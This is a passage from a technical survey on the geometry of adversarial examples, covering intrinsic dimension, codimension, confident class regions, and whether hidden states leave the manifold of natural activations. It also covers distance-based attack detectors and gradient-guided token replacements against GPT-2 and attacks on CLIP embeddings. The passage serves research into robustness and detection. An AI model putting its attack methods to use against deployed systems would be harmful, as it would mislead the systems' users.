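Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2021), in *High intrinsic dimensionality facilitates adversarial attack*, approach the question through retrieval, the task of finding the stored items closest to a query. Suppose the number of items within a distance r of the query grows like r^ℓ, where ℓ is the local intrinsic dimension. If an item is the k-th nearest and the attacker wants it to be the j-th nearest, the two distances have a ratio of about (j/k)^(1/ℓ). Moving the item straight towards the query therefore takes a fraction

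1 − (j/k)^(1/ℓ)

of its original distance. To bring the 100th neighbour into first place, the attacker must cover 60% of the distance when ℓ is 5, 21% when it is 20, and 4.5% when it is 100. The ambient dimension does not appear in the formula.

*An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (Furon, 2020) shows that the required move varies from query to query. This corrects a theorem from the work above, which Furon co-authored, that any move slightly longer than the formula's value is sure to succeed. For very large collections, the required move follows the distribution of 1 − B^(1/ℓ), where B is a beta variable with parameters j and k − j. In the example above, a move of exactly the formula's length succeeds only about 37% of the time, whatever ℓ is. The required move still depends on ℓ, and Furon's distribution closely fits six large datasets,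 four of them with a billion items each.

A change of rank is not in itself a classification error, and the argument does not involve a trained network. For classifiers, the best evidence about intrinsic dimension comes from the concentric spheres, where Gilmer and colleagues kept the codimension at 1. Errors were about four times closer to the data in 500 dimensions than in 100. Photographs have an estimated intrinsic dimension closer to 20, far below the range in which the attack on the spheres still found errors.

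### Codimension and the tube around the data

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that the number of directions leading off the data manifold affects a classifier's vulnerability. To withstand all perturbations of length up to ε, a classifier must be correct at every point within distance ε of the manifold. These points form a tube around it. The manifold has k dimensions, but the tube has all d dimensions of the surrounding space, so learning to classify the tube is a much larger task than learning to classify the manifold.

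Adversarial training makes the classifier correct in balls of radius ε around the n training points. To compare volumes, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell bound the total volume of the balls from above by assuming that they do not overlap. They bound the tube's volume from below by attaching a ball of dimension d − k to every point of the manifold, in the normal directions. Provided ε is small enough for these not to collide, the share of the tube that the training balls cover is at most about

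(2π / (d − k))^(k/2) · ε^k · n / vol(M).

For any fixed training set, the fraction of the tube that it covers goes to zero as the codimension d − k grows. With k = 20 and d = 3,072, covering the tube would take nearly 10²⁷ training points for every piece of the manifold with the volume of a 20-dimensional cube of side ε.

Comparing volumes overstates the problem, however. Suppose the manifold is flat and every point on it lies within a distance s of a training point. Then every point in the tube lies within √(ε² + s²) of a training point. If s is a tenth of ε, balls with a radius only 0.5% larger would cover the entire tube. In high dimensions, a small increase in radius greatly increases a ball's volume, so the original balls can miss nearly all of the tube's volume even though every point in the tube is very close to one of them. The theoretical model of adversarial training also allows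 a classifier to behave arbitrarily just outside the training balls, which real networks do not do.

A second theorem compares this model with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest training point. Take two flat, parallel k-dimensional squares, one for each class, at a distance of 2. A point in the tube around one square lies at least 2 − ε from the other. The nearest-neighbour classifier is therefore safe if √(ε² + s²) ≤ 2 − ε, which simplifies to s ≤ 2√(1 − ε). Adversarial training with balls of radius 1, the largest that do not cross the ideal boundary, requires √(ε² + s²) ≤ 1, or s ≤ √(1 − ε²). The number of training points grows like 1/s^k, so adversarial training needs

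2^k · (1 + ε)^(−k/2) ≥ 2^(k/2)

times as many. For k = 20, that is at least 1,024 times as many. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell present this as a weakness in high codimension, but the exponent contains only the intrinsic dimension.

Their experiments vary codimension while keeping the manifold's other properties fixed. In one, the classes are two circles with radii 1 and 3, each with 1,000 training points, and adding unused coordinates to the space raises the codimension. On average over 20 training runs, ordinary networks became steadily less robust as codimension rose. The circles are so densely sampled that ordinary classification errors cannot account for this. In another experiment, the classes are two parallel planes, and the networks were adversarially trained with ε = 1. Attacks shorter than 1 still succeeded, and the length needed fell as codimension rose. Increasing the training set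 from 450 to 6,498 points helped, mostly at low codimension, but a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 points made no errors.

The advantage of nearest neighbours is less clear on MNIST. Perturbations with an L∞ size of 0.5 reduced an adversarially trained network to 0% accuracy and left the nearest-neighbour classifier at 78%, but they were designed to fool the network. An attack designed for nearest neighbours fooled that classifier but not the network. Some of the resulting digits had begun to look like the target class, which suggests that their true class had partly changed too.

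Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the directions of one-step gradient perturbations on the circles. The table compares how many lay within 10 degrees of the normal space with the share expected for random perturbations.

| Codimension | Adversarial | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

At low codimension, adversarial perturbations are far more perpendicular to the manifold than random ones. Any sensible classifier would show this, because the main normal direction is the radius, which separates the two classes, and the classifier's gradient would follow it. At codimension 500, adversarial perturbations are slightly less perpendicular than random ones. Both are nearly perpendicular, as expected when most directions are normal to the manifold, and the same is true of the measurements on images. The fall in robustness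 as codimension rises is therefore stronger evidence than these angles that codimension matters.

### The gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, attribute the vulnerability to the codimension g = D − d, which they call the "dimension gap", where D is the ambient and d the intrinsic dimension. They add a reason for it to matter even after training has run to completion.

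In one model, each input starts near one of k cluster centres in d dimensions, and a distance-preserving map places it in D dimensions. Each cluster then receives its own random shift, with variance τ² in every coordinate, and each input receives a little noise. A two-layer network trained for long enough approaches a solution in which every first-layer weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs. The trained weights keep growing, so the random initial weights, on which Melamed and colleagues based their bound, become negligible by comparison. But the weights still have components outside the d signal directions, because the training inputs include the clusters' shifts, which lie mostly outside those directions.

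An attacker can exploit this by adding up the off-manifold parts of the shifts, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other, and moving an input along the result. Haldar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, some perturbation of this kind succeeds with an L2 length of at most a constant times

d / (c√(k g τ²)),

where c is the share of clusters in the smaller class. For a perturbation along the manifold, the corresponding bound is √(d / (k(2 + τ²))) / c.

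The first bound does not go to zero as the gap g grows. The assumptions limit τ² to about d/D, and at that value gτ² approaches d, so the two bounds differ only by a constant factor. The off-manifold bound does go to zero in the L∞ norm, because spreading a fixed L2 length over more coordinates changes each one less. Both results are upper limits, so they do not establish which kind of error is closer.

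The attack direction also helps predict the class, because it is a signed sum of shifts that differ between clusters. This makes it a useful but fragile feature of the kind that Ilyas and colleagues describe. It is also perpendicular to the flat piece of manifold on which the image's own cluster lies, so in this model an attack can leave one cluster's manifold by using a real difference between clusters.

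Simulations with d = 100 agreed with the theory. As D grew, the L2 perturbation needed to reduce accuracy to 10% fell and then levelled off, and unrestricted attacks moved less along the manifold. Smaller initial weights or weight decay helped only slightly. Melamed and colleagues' bound would also level off, because the fraction of directions that lead off the data cannot exceed 1.

In a second simulation, with D fixed at 2,000, networks became more robust as the intrinsic dimension d rose, contrary to what the retrieval results and the spheres suggest. But raising d at fixed D also lowers the codimension, and in this simulation it moves the cluster centres farther apart, because their typical distance from the origin is √d. Greater separation between clusters would make a classifier more robust on its own, so the simulation does not show that a higher intrinsic dimension protects it.

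Haldar and colleagues also put grey borders around MNIST digits. A border three pixels wide raises the ambient dimension from 784 to 1,156 and leaves every distance between images unchanged. Wider borders made convolutional networks easier to fool under both the L2 and L∞ norms, although the required L2 perturbation again levelled off. The L∞ result also held on Fashion-MNIST. This clearly shows that directions in which the data do not vary can add vulnerability. It does not test the proposed mechanism, though, because the border is the same for every cluster. Random weights left over from initialization could produce the same result, and so could weights on the constant grey pixels that act like an extra bias.

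One estimate of the intrinsic dimension of dog and church photographs rose only from 29 to 31 as the images grew from 64 to 128 to 320 pixels per side, while the ambient dimension rose from 12,288 to 307,200. Networks with about 99% accuracy at each size became more vulnerable to L∞ attacks as resolution rose. Intrinsic dimension barely changed, so it cannot explain this trend. Ambient dimension and codimension grew together, however, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

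### The region a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues look at a dimension of the classifier rather than of the data. For each class, they define a network's perceptual manifold as the set of all images to which the network gives that label with more than 90% probability. They hypothesize that this manifold fills so much of image space that every image lies close to it.

They sample the set by starting from uniform random noise, in which each coordinate is an independent number between 0 and 1. Gradient steps raise the log-probability of the class, any coordinate that leaves the range returns to its edge, and the search stops when the probability passes 0.9. They then estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio comes from the variances λ₁, λ₂, … along the samples' principal directions:

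(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

One estimate of the dimension is 1 if all the variation lies in one direction and 3,072 if the variation is equal in all 3,072 directions. The other estimate compares the distances r₁ and r₂ from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a manifold of dimension d, the ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds a number μ with probability μ^(−d), so ratios close to 1 indicate a high dimension.

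For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 95% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack, the participation ratio is about 3,060, compared with about 10 for natural images of a class. The neighbour method gives at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the natural images. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 has a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gives similar values for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of meaningless letters.

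To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues model the set as a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre in a D-dimensional cube. The difference between two random points in the cube has variance 1/6 in each coordinate. The D − d coordinates outside the ellipsoid's own space therefore contribute (D − d)/6 to the squared distance. Inside that space, the random point lies about √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part beyond the ellipsoid's effective radius R counts. The expected squared distance is approximately

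(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. For radii spread evenly between 6 and 30, they report a fall from about 500 at low dimension to about 50 at full dimension. The formula itself gives about 11 at full dimension. Even that corresponds to a distance of 3.3, about ten times the average perturbation of 0.3 that fooled the CIFAR-10 network of Shamir and colleagues. The model explains why a region might be nearer, but not why it is as near as adversarial examples are.

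In plots of 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to 71%, accuracy under attack clearly tends to fall as the participation ratio rises. The most robust networks have ratios of about 250, still far above 10. The squared distance from random noise to the region is about 600 for the lowest-dimensional regions and falls towards zero for the highest-dimensional ones. Distances from natural images also shrink as dimension rises. In the most robust network, three classes with ratios between 80 and 140 produced samples recognisable as a horse, a dog and a deer. Samples from high-dimensional regions look like noise.

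### Dimension or extent?

The region of images to which a network gives a probability above 0.9 has a strict dimension of 3,072 for every network, however robust. The network's probabilities change continuously with the input, so if an image is in the region, so are all images sufficiently close to it. This makes the region an open set. The set of images that a person would call a cat also has this dimension, since a picture of a cat still looks like a cat after a faint speck of noise is added. Salvatore and colleagues compare the network's whole region with a collection of photographs, rather than with everything a person would call a cat.

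Networks can differ in how far the region extends in each direction, but the participation ratio measures only how evenly the samples spread across directions. A tiny ball around a single photograph would have a ratio of 3,072 and still be far from almost every other point. Under the ellipsoid formula, a full-dimensional ellipsoid with an effective radius of 1 has an expected squared distance of about 468, only slightly less than the 512 for a single point. Additional dimensions therefore bring the region much closer to other points only if the region is large in those dimensions.

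The neighbour estimates kept rising as the number of samples grew to a million, as expected for an open set that the samples cannot fill. They rank the networks consistently at a given sample size, but they do not estimate a fixed dimension.

The sampling method could also create some of the correlation. A million samples of the starting noise alone would have an estimated participation ratio of about 3,063. If a network assigns the class confidently after a tiny step, the samples are still almost pure noise, so the ratio must be near 3,060. If the search travels far, it replaces more of the noise with structure. A short distance would then produce a high ratio, rather than a high-dimensional region producing a short distance. The flat frequency spectrum of the samples from ordinary networks fits this explanation.

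Using the same confidence threshold for every network also makes ordinary and robust networks harder to compare. Ordinary networks often assign 95% probability or more to test images they classify correctly, while robust ones typically assign 60% to 70%. Many natural images therefore already meet a 90% threshold on ordinary networks, but typical images must be changed more to meet it on robust ones. Setting the threshold at each network's median confidence on natural images would remove this difference.

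One of the 18 networks is also hard to reconcile with a strict version of the hypothesis. It classifies 43% of images correctly under attack, although its participation ratios range from about 1,400 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. A network can therefore be substantially robust with a ratio close to the maximum. The correlation is still interesting because none of the networks was trained to lower its participation ratio, but only an experiment that directly reduced the region's extent could show that the reduction causes robustness. The samples are strong evidence for a narrower claim, that ordinary networks confidently label vast numbers of images far from any natural one.

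### Why spheres and letters gave different answers

Codimension helps reconcile two results that look contradictory. On the spheres, Gilmer and colleagues found that the average distance to the nearest error could increase only if the network made fewer errors. On artificial letters and other images, Stutz and colleagues found that regular adversarial examples remained about as easy to find when test error fell.

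The spheres have 499 directions along the manifold and one off it, the radius, which decides the label. A random perturbation has 99.8% of its squared length along the sphere, where test points also fall, so test error measures mistakes in nearly all the directions open to an attacker. The artificial letters, by contrast, each vary in only six of 784 directions. Testing on these letters doesn't show how a network behaves in the other 778, so it can classify every letter correctly and still be fragile in those directions.

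The two studies agree when one compares the same kind of attack. On the letters, attacks confined to the manifold became less successful as test error fell, which is consistent with the results on the spheres. Gilmer and colleagues' digit networks also fit this explanation. MNIST has a high codimension, and the adversarially trained network made more errors there than the ordinary one, but its errors were farther from the data.

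The datasets also differ in intrinsic dimension, which lets training points cover the letters far more densely than the spheres. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's circles partly separate intrinsic dimension from codimension. The circles have intrinsic dimension 1 and the training points cover them densely, yet robustness still fell as unused coordinates were added. The missing experiment would add unused coordinates to the 500-dimensional spheres. If codimension explains the disagreement, unrestricted attacks on the spheres should then become easier without any rise in test error.

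### What a measure-geometric theory adds

Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, asks how quickly the share of vulnerable data grows as the attacker's limit rises. Let φ(x) be the smallest perturbation that takes a point x on the manifold to the decision boundary. The vulnerable share at limit δ is the probability that φ(x) ≤ δ. Under regularity assumptions, raising the limit from δ to δ + t adds a share that each region of the manifold contributes in proportion to t^γ, up to constant factors, with

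γ = (m − q) / β.

Here m is the intrinsic dimension, q is the number of directions along the manifold in which φ does not change to first order, and β describes how steeply φ rises in the remaining directions. If φ changes steadily in one direction and stays constant in the others, then q = m − 1, β = 1 and γ = 1, so doubling a small t doubles the added share, whether the manifold has 20 dimensions or 500. If φ rises steadily in all m directions from a lower-dimensional starting set, as it would around an isolated point, then γ = m.

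Neither ambient dimension nor codimension appears in the exponent, and in the simplest case intrinsic dimension cancels out too. They can still matter by affecting φ itself. A steep slope in thousands of normal directions, for example, would make φ small everywhere on the manifold. Huang takes φ as given, so the theory describes how vulnerability spreads over the data but not why the boundary is close. It does distinguish between whether a nearby boundary exists and whether an attack can reach it, which matters whenever a failed attack is used as evidence of robustness.

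### Varying one dimension at a time

The existing experiments change the three dimensions in different combinations:

| Experiment | Ambient | Intrinsic | Codimension | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged CIFAR-10, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues | Rises | Fixed | Rises | Falls |
| Spheres, Gilmer and colleagues | Rises | Rises | Fixed at 1 | Falls |
| Circles, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell | Rises | Fixed at 1 | Rises | Falls |
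| Clusters, Haldar and colleagues | Rises | Fixed at 100 | Rises | Falls, then levels off |
| Clusters, Haldar and colleagues | Fixed at 2,000 | Rises | Falls | Rises |

In all four experiments where robustness falls, ambient dimension rises, but so does either intrinsic dimension or codimension. Because ambient dimension is the sum of the other two, a decisive experiment would hold each of the three fixed in turn while the other two change. Spheres suit this well because their manifold and true labels are known exactly. Researchers could use spheres with intrinsic dimensions of 9, 99 and 499, embed each in spaces of 500, 1,000 and 3,072 dimensions, and rotate them randomly so that no coordinate is special. A further series would keep the codimension at 1. The radii would stay at 1 and 1.3 throughout, so that the classes don't move further apart as they do in the cluster simulations.

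Every network would need to reach the same measurable test error, since on the spheres that error limits the distance to the nearest mistake. For each new point, the researchers would find the shortest successful perturbation along the sphere, the shortest normal to it, and the shortest in any direction. They would record each perturbation's L2 length and largest coordinate, so that they would not mistake a perturbation spread over more coordinates for greater vulnerability. Repeating the experiment with small initial weights would test the leftover-weight explanation.

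If concentration on the manifold causes the vulnerability, the distance along the sphere should shrink roughly as one over the square root of the intrinsic dimension, and adding coordinates should not change it. If leftover weights cause it, unrestricted attacks should become easier as the fraction of normal directions rises, then level off, and small initial weights should remove most of this effect. To show that ambient dimension matters by itself, an experiment would have to find an effect where neither explanation predicts one.

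Researchers could use the same networks to test the hypothesis about confident regions. A sampler that starts from points on the spheres and moves around within the region would measure its extent separately in tangent and normal directions, without the spread of random noise affecting the result. Researchers could then penalise that extent while training some networks without adversarial examples, to test whether a smaller region makes a network more robust or is only a by-product of robustness.

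## Do hidden states leave the manifold of natural activations?

Many detectors of adversarial examples measure distances between hidden states rather than between images. They depend on the activation manifold at a layer, which is the set of hidden states that natural inputs produce there. If M is the data manifold and the layers up to that point compute the function φ, the activation manifold is φ(M). Like the data manifold, it is an idealisation. A layer can fold M or make it cross itself, so φ(M) may not be smooth.

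### A one-way inference

By definition, the activation manifold at each layer contains the hidden states of all natural inputs. If an input's hidden state lies off this manifold at any layer, the input must therefore lie off the data manifold. The reverse does not follow, because a layer can give the same output for many inputs, so an input off the data manifold may produce the same hidden state as a natural input.

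In the earlier two-dimensional example, all natural data lie on the line x₂ = 0 and the true label is the sign of x₁. Suppose the network has one hidden unit, h = x₁ + 10x₂, and outputs the sign of h. A natural input (x₁, 0) gives h = x₁, so the activation manifold is the whole number line. An attacker moves (1, 0) to (1, −0.2), which lies off the data line and gives h = 1 − 2 = −1. The natural input (−1, 0), which belongs to the other class, also gives h = −1, so no measurement of this unit can distinguish the two inputs.

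Adding a second hidden unit, h₂ = x₁ − 10x₂, would make the attack detectable. Natural inputs give both units equal values, so the activation manifold is a diagonal line in the plane. The attacked input is only 0.2 from the data line, but its activations, (−1, 3), are about 2.8 from the diagonal. If the next layer keeps only the first unit, this displacement disappears again.

Each layer computes its output from the previous hidden state, so a state on the activation manifold at one layer stays on it at every later layer. A natural hidden state late in the network is therefore no evidence that the input was natural. It does help locate the error, which must lie in the earlier layers because the remaining ones respond exactly as they would to a natural input. On-manifold adversarial examples, such as the misclassified letters that Stutz and colleagues found, have natural hidden states at every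 layer.

### How a perturbation changes from layer to layer

For a small displacement, the Jacobian of a layer (the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs) gives the displacement at the next layer. Let t be the part of the displacement tangent to the activation manifold, and n the normal part. After one layer they become approximately

t′ = At + Cn and n′ = Dn,

where A, C and D are blocks of the Jacobian. Tangent movement never produces normal movement, because a layer carries any curve in one activation manifold to a curve in the next. Normal movement can stay normal, through D, or turn into movement along the manifold, through C.

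Suppose a perturbation of length 1 starts out normal (perpendicular) to the activation manifold. Each layer halves the normal part, adds tangent movement equal to half the normal part's previous length, and increases any earlier tangent movement by half. After three layers, the normal part is 0.125 and the tangent part is about 1.6, so more than 99% of the squared length is along the manifold. If each layer doubled the normal part instead, the normal part would be 8 and the tangent part about 4.6. Whether hidden states end up off the manifold therefore depends on how much each layer scales the normal and tangent parts, and how much tangent movement it produces from the normal part.

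The network's outputs on natural data determine A, but not C or D. *How to track your tangent space* proves a version of this for the map from a hidden layer to the final layer, using the map's derivative in directions normal to the activation manifold, averaged over the manifold. One can change the map so that any linear map B is added to this average, without changing the output for any natural hidden state, provided that B is zero in every direction that is tangent to the manifold at almost every point. Like the theorem of Anders and colleagues about classifiers, this shows only that such functions exist.

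*How to track your tangent space* reports that, in three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the sizes of the tangent and normal parts of the Jacobian were in line with the number of directions in each. This suggests that derivatives in normal directions are not unusually large in trained networks. The result resembles the one for image gradients, where normal directions mattered mainly because there were so many of them.

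The width of a layer also limits how many directions can be normal (perpendicular) to its activation manifold. A classifier for ten classes ends in ten scores. If natural images vary in about 20 independent directions, they may be able to move all ten scores independently, which would leave no normal directions at that layer. Confident errors are especially hard to distinguish from correct predictions there. An altered cat image that the network labels "deer" with probability 0.99 has nearly the same output as a real deer image that gets 0.99.

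In *Fortified Networks*, Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2018) raised this possibility for late hidden layers too. They noted that checking the output probabilities could identify only unnatural combinations of classes.

### Hidden states that match another image's

An attacker can aim for a natural hidden state directly. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took a source image and an unrelated guide image, and searched for an altered source with the guide's hidden state:

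min over I of ‖φ(I) − φ(guide)‖², with ‖I − source‖∞ < 10/255.

Most of the experiments used Caffenet, a convolutional network for ImageNet photographs. In its last hidden layer, which has 4,096 units, the search reduced the distance between the altered picture's state and the guide's to 12% of its original value on average. The altered picture still looked like the source, but in 95 of 100 cases the network gave it the guide's class. In 71% of cases, its hidden state had the same three nearest neighbours as the guide's.

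To test whether these states were natural, Sabour and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to 15 of the guide's 20 nearest neighbours and centred it on the guide. Under this distribution, the altered images' states looked typical of natural states near the guide. But the test has limited power. Fifteen points span at most 14 directions, so the fitted distribution treats the other 4,082 or more alike, and the test could miss a displacement in one of them. The search had also pulled each state towards the guide's, the centre of the distribution. The result is strong evidence that a hidden state can lie very close to a natural one, but weaker evidence that it lies on the activation manifold.

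The match does not depend on what the network has learned. The search reduced the distance to 26% of its original value with random weights, and it reached 12% with random orthonormal weights, the same as in the trained network. One likely reason is that the attacker can change many more values than it has to match. Caffenet's input has 154,587 coordinates, about 38 for each unit in that layer. On handwritten digits and low-resolution images, the search often failed unless the changes were large enough to see.

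*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) concludes that hidden states do not encode the high-level content of images, because two images can have similar hidden states but different high-level content.

Ordinary attacks, which aim only for a wrong label, produced less natural hidden states in the same network. When Sabour and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that would produce a given label, the resulting states were not especially close to their nearest natural neighbours, and the normal distribution fitted them poorly. Such an attack stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary, so it may leave the state between classes.

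Attacks that continue past the decision boundary move the hidden state further. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for 400 passes through the data. The hidden states before the final layer formed ten tight clusters, one per class, with angles of about 96 degrees between the cluster means, a pattern known as neural collapse. After ten steps of PGD with a limit of 8/255, the mean state of the attacked images assigned to each class was only a small angle from that class's original mean. The paper calls this "cluster leaping". Random noise of a similar size hardly changed the clusters.

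Unlike natural states, the perturbed states had class means of unequal length, and they were more scattered around those means. Averages can also hide movement off the manifold. If each of 5,000 images in a class moved in an unrelated direction normal to the manifold, the mean would move only about 1/70 as far as a typical image. So the experiment shows that perturbed states move towards the wrong class's region, but not that each one ends up inside it.

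*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports an earlier result in the same direction, from the last convolutional layer. The great majority of adversarial images had hidden states much closer to those of real images of the target class than their visible content would suggest.

### Hidden states that stand out

Other measurements find hidden states that do not look natural. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, applied to hidden states the local intrinsic dimension (LID) from Amsaleg and colleagues' retrieval argument, which measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. If F(r) is the probability that a random natural state lies within distance r, the formal definition is

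LID = lim r·F′(r) / F(r), as r → 0.

In practice, one estimates it from the distances r₁, …, r_k to the k nearest natural neighbours, in increasing order:

LID ≈ −[ (1/k) Σ log(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹.

The estimate is high when the neighbours are all at nearly the same distance. Ma and colleagues expected high estimates for adversarial examples because the region around each one extends in many more directions than the data manifold does.

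A simpler explanation is also possible. Suppose a state has three natural neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, which gives an estimate of 2.0. Now move the state a distance of 3 perpendicular to the surface that holds those neighbours. The distances become √10, √13 and √18, and the estimate rises to 6.6, although the natural states have not changed. A high estimate may therefore mean only that a state is far from the manifold compared with the spacing of its neighbours. (The limit itself does not exist for a point off the manifold, because no natural state lies within a small enough distance of it.)

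Ma and colleagues estimated local intrinsic dimensionality in a 12-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, using 20 neighbours from random batches of 100 natural images. At the output layer, the estimates were much higher for images altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack than for natural images. Images with random noise of the same size had estimates like those of natural images. This control makes the result better evidence than comparing only attacked and clean images.

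It is surprising that the difference is clearest at the output layer if late layers tend to make errors look natural. Carlini–Wagner attacks with default settings may stop near the boundary, where the network's low confidence distinguishes their outputs from those of most natural images. But low confidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Ma and colleagues also found high LID estimates for an attack that ran for 50 steps whether or not it had already succeeded. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, varied the attack's confidence and reported that LID had limited ability to characterise the results. They also found it ineffective for adversarial examples made against a different network.

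Lamb and colleagues used reconstruction error instead. They added denoising autoencoders to a network's hidden layers, each of which learns to recover a clean hidden state from a noisy copy. For small noise of variance σ², an ideal autoencoder r satisfies

(r(h) − h) / σ² ≈ ∇ log p(h),

where p is the density of natural hidden states. Its correction therefore points towards more probable states, and a large correction suggests a state off the manifold. This is a heuristic, because the correction is also zero at a minimum of the density, and the autoencoder may be inaccurate far from any training example.

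Lamb and colleagues found that autoencoders had larger reconstruction errors on adversarial MNIST examples than on clean images. When they made the autoencoders smaller, the ratio between the two errors stayed fairly constant in the hidden layer but fell rapidly for autoencoders applied to pixels. They concluded that points off the manifold are easier to recognise in hidden space, where the manifold is flatter. However, their method trains the network and the autoencoders together, so the hidden states may have adapted to the autoencoders, unlike those of an ordinary network. They also did not compare the adversarial examples with random noise of equal size.

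The most direct recent measurements come from *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which attacked the version of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder and compared the final embeddings of clean and altered photographs. The altered photographs' embeddings had more of their squared length in directions that clean embeddings rarely use. Ten principal components of the clean embeddings also reconstructed the altered embeddings less accurately than the clean ones.

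The theory behind this result is weaker than the measurements. In its formula, the strongest attack multiplies each component of the embedding by λ/(σ + λ), where σ is the variance of clean embeddings in that direction and λ is positive. This shrinks high-variance components most, so low-variance ones make up a larger share of the embedding, but no component grows. Absolute movement away from the clean subspace must therefore come from something the formula leaves out.

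The attacker's aim explains much of the difference between these results and those of Sabour and colleagues. The attacks on CLIP push an embedding away from its original value without a set target, and most directions away from a thin manifold lead off it. Sabour and colleagues' search uses a guide image to pull the state towards a natural one. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues saw something similar in ALBEF, a model that merges image and text in a later module. On two retrieval datasets, when they attacked the merged representation instead of the image encoder's output, the encoder's output stayed about as close to clean neighbours as it was for an unaltered image.

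Distances to clean neighbours also separated altered images from clean ones in CLIP's vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues measured low-variance directions only in the convolutional encoder, so it is less clear how a transformer's states leave the natural region.

### Early and late layers

The effect of a perturbation builds up with depth. Sabour and colleagues measured what share of the units active for either the source or the altered image were active for both:

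| Layer of Caffenet | Attack on hidden state | Attack on label |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 78% | 94% |
| Third convolutional | 60% | 85% |
| Fifth convolutional | 33% | 70% |
| Last hidden | 12% | 39% |

Both attacks leave the first layer largely unchanged but alter most of the active units by the last layer. The label attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label, which may explain part of the difference between the columns.

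Su and colleagues found the same trend in CIFAR-10 networks. In early layers, perturbed images clustered by true class about as well as clean ones. A simple classifier that assigned each early hidden state to the class with the nearest mean got about 40% of adversarial examples right, while the full network got none. This shows that much of the information about the true class survives the early layers, but it does not measure the simple classifier's robustness, because the attack did not target that classifier. Similarly, in the network of Ma and colleagues, LID separated adversarial from natural states only after the convolutional layers, from the fully connected layers onwards.

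Early states may still be off the activation manifold. By the one-way rule, a state that is off the manifold late in the network was also off it in every earlier layer. The early displacement must then be small compared with natural variation, or lie in directions that these measures don't capture.

Splitting each displacement into tangent and normal parts would settle the question. *How to track your tangent space* suggests finding the tangent space by multiplying the tangent directions at the input by the Jacobian of the layers up to the hidden state, rather than estimating it from neighbouring hidden states. In a small network with a known internal structure, the Jacobian recovered the tangent space almost perfectly, while neighbours gave a noisy estimate. Most of the measurements above rely on neighbours. Researchers could apply the Jacobian method layer by layer to Bordt and colleagues'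 generated digits.

Adversarial training keeps perturbed hidden states closer to their own class. In Su and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, the hidden states of clean and perturbed training images formed clusters with the same means. TRADES, another robust training method, did not produce such clusters, so robustness does not require them.

*Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) compares 48 small networks trained on MNIST. The strongest one-step attack moved the last hidden states by 41% of the typical distance between two clean states in ordinary networks, and by 21% in networks trained on the same attack. The paper measures these distances in a three-dimensional map that links each clean state to its perturbed copy. The map can show that a state moved, but not whether it left a manifold in the original 64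 dimensions.

### Language models

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model converts each token into a vector from a fixed table. A slightly altered vector usually does not match any token, so an attacker who can only supply text has to replace, insert or delete tokens. The obvious way to limit the size of the change is to limit the number of edits, and the edits should preserve the text's meaning, which corresponds to leaving the label unchanged. If the edited text is natural, all its hidden states are natural by definition, even if the model handles it badly.

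Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compared adversarial edits with random ones in 300 passages. They randomly chose up to 30% of the token positions in each passage. At each position, the attack used the gradient to shortlist 50 replacement tokens and kept the one that most increased the model's prediction loss. For the control, they put random tokens in the same positions. In GPT-2, the loss rose from 3.9 on clean text to 8.5 with random replacements and 11.0 with adversarial ones.

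The attack also changed the hidden states more than random tokens did. It made them less similar to the clean states and raised their estimated intrinsic dimension further. Chan and colleagues calculated this dimension from each state's two nearest neighbours. Because the positions were matched, the number and place of the edits cannot explain the difference. But both measures compare whole collections of states, so they do not show how far any one state lies from the states that natural text produces.

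These edits are also large. Replacing nearly a third of a passage usually destroys its meaning, so the result is an unnatural text rather than an adversarial example in the usual sense. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that disrupting a prompt's meaning raises the dimension of its hidden states even without an attacker. In experiments by Chan and colleagues, random synonym replacements, which keep more of the meaning, changed the dimension comparatively little. Much of the rise under attack may therefore come from damage to the text.

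## What each view implies for detecting attacks by distance

Some detectors flag an input as adversarial if its hidden state lies far from those of natural inputs. The usual justification is the off-manifold hypothesis. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), for example, explains a standard distance score by saying that adversarial perturbations tend to push inputs off the natural data manifold. However, the score measures distance between hidden states, not whether the inputs themselves are off the manifold.

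### Where the input and its hidden state lie

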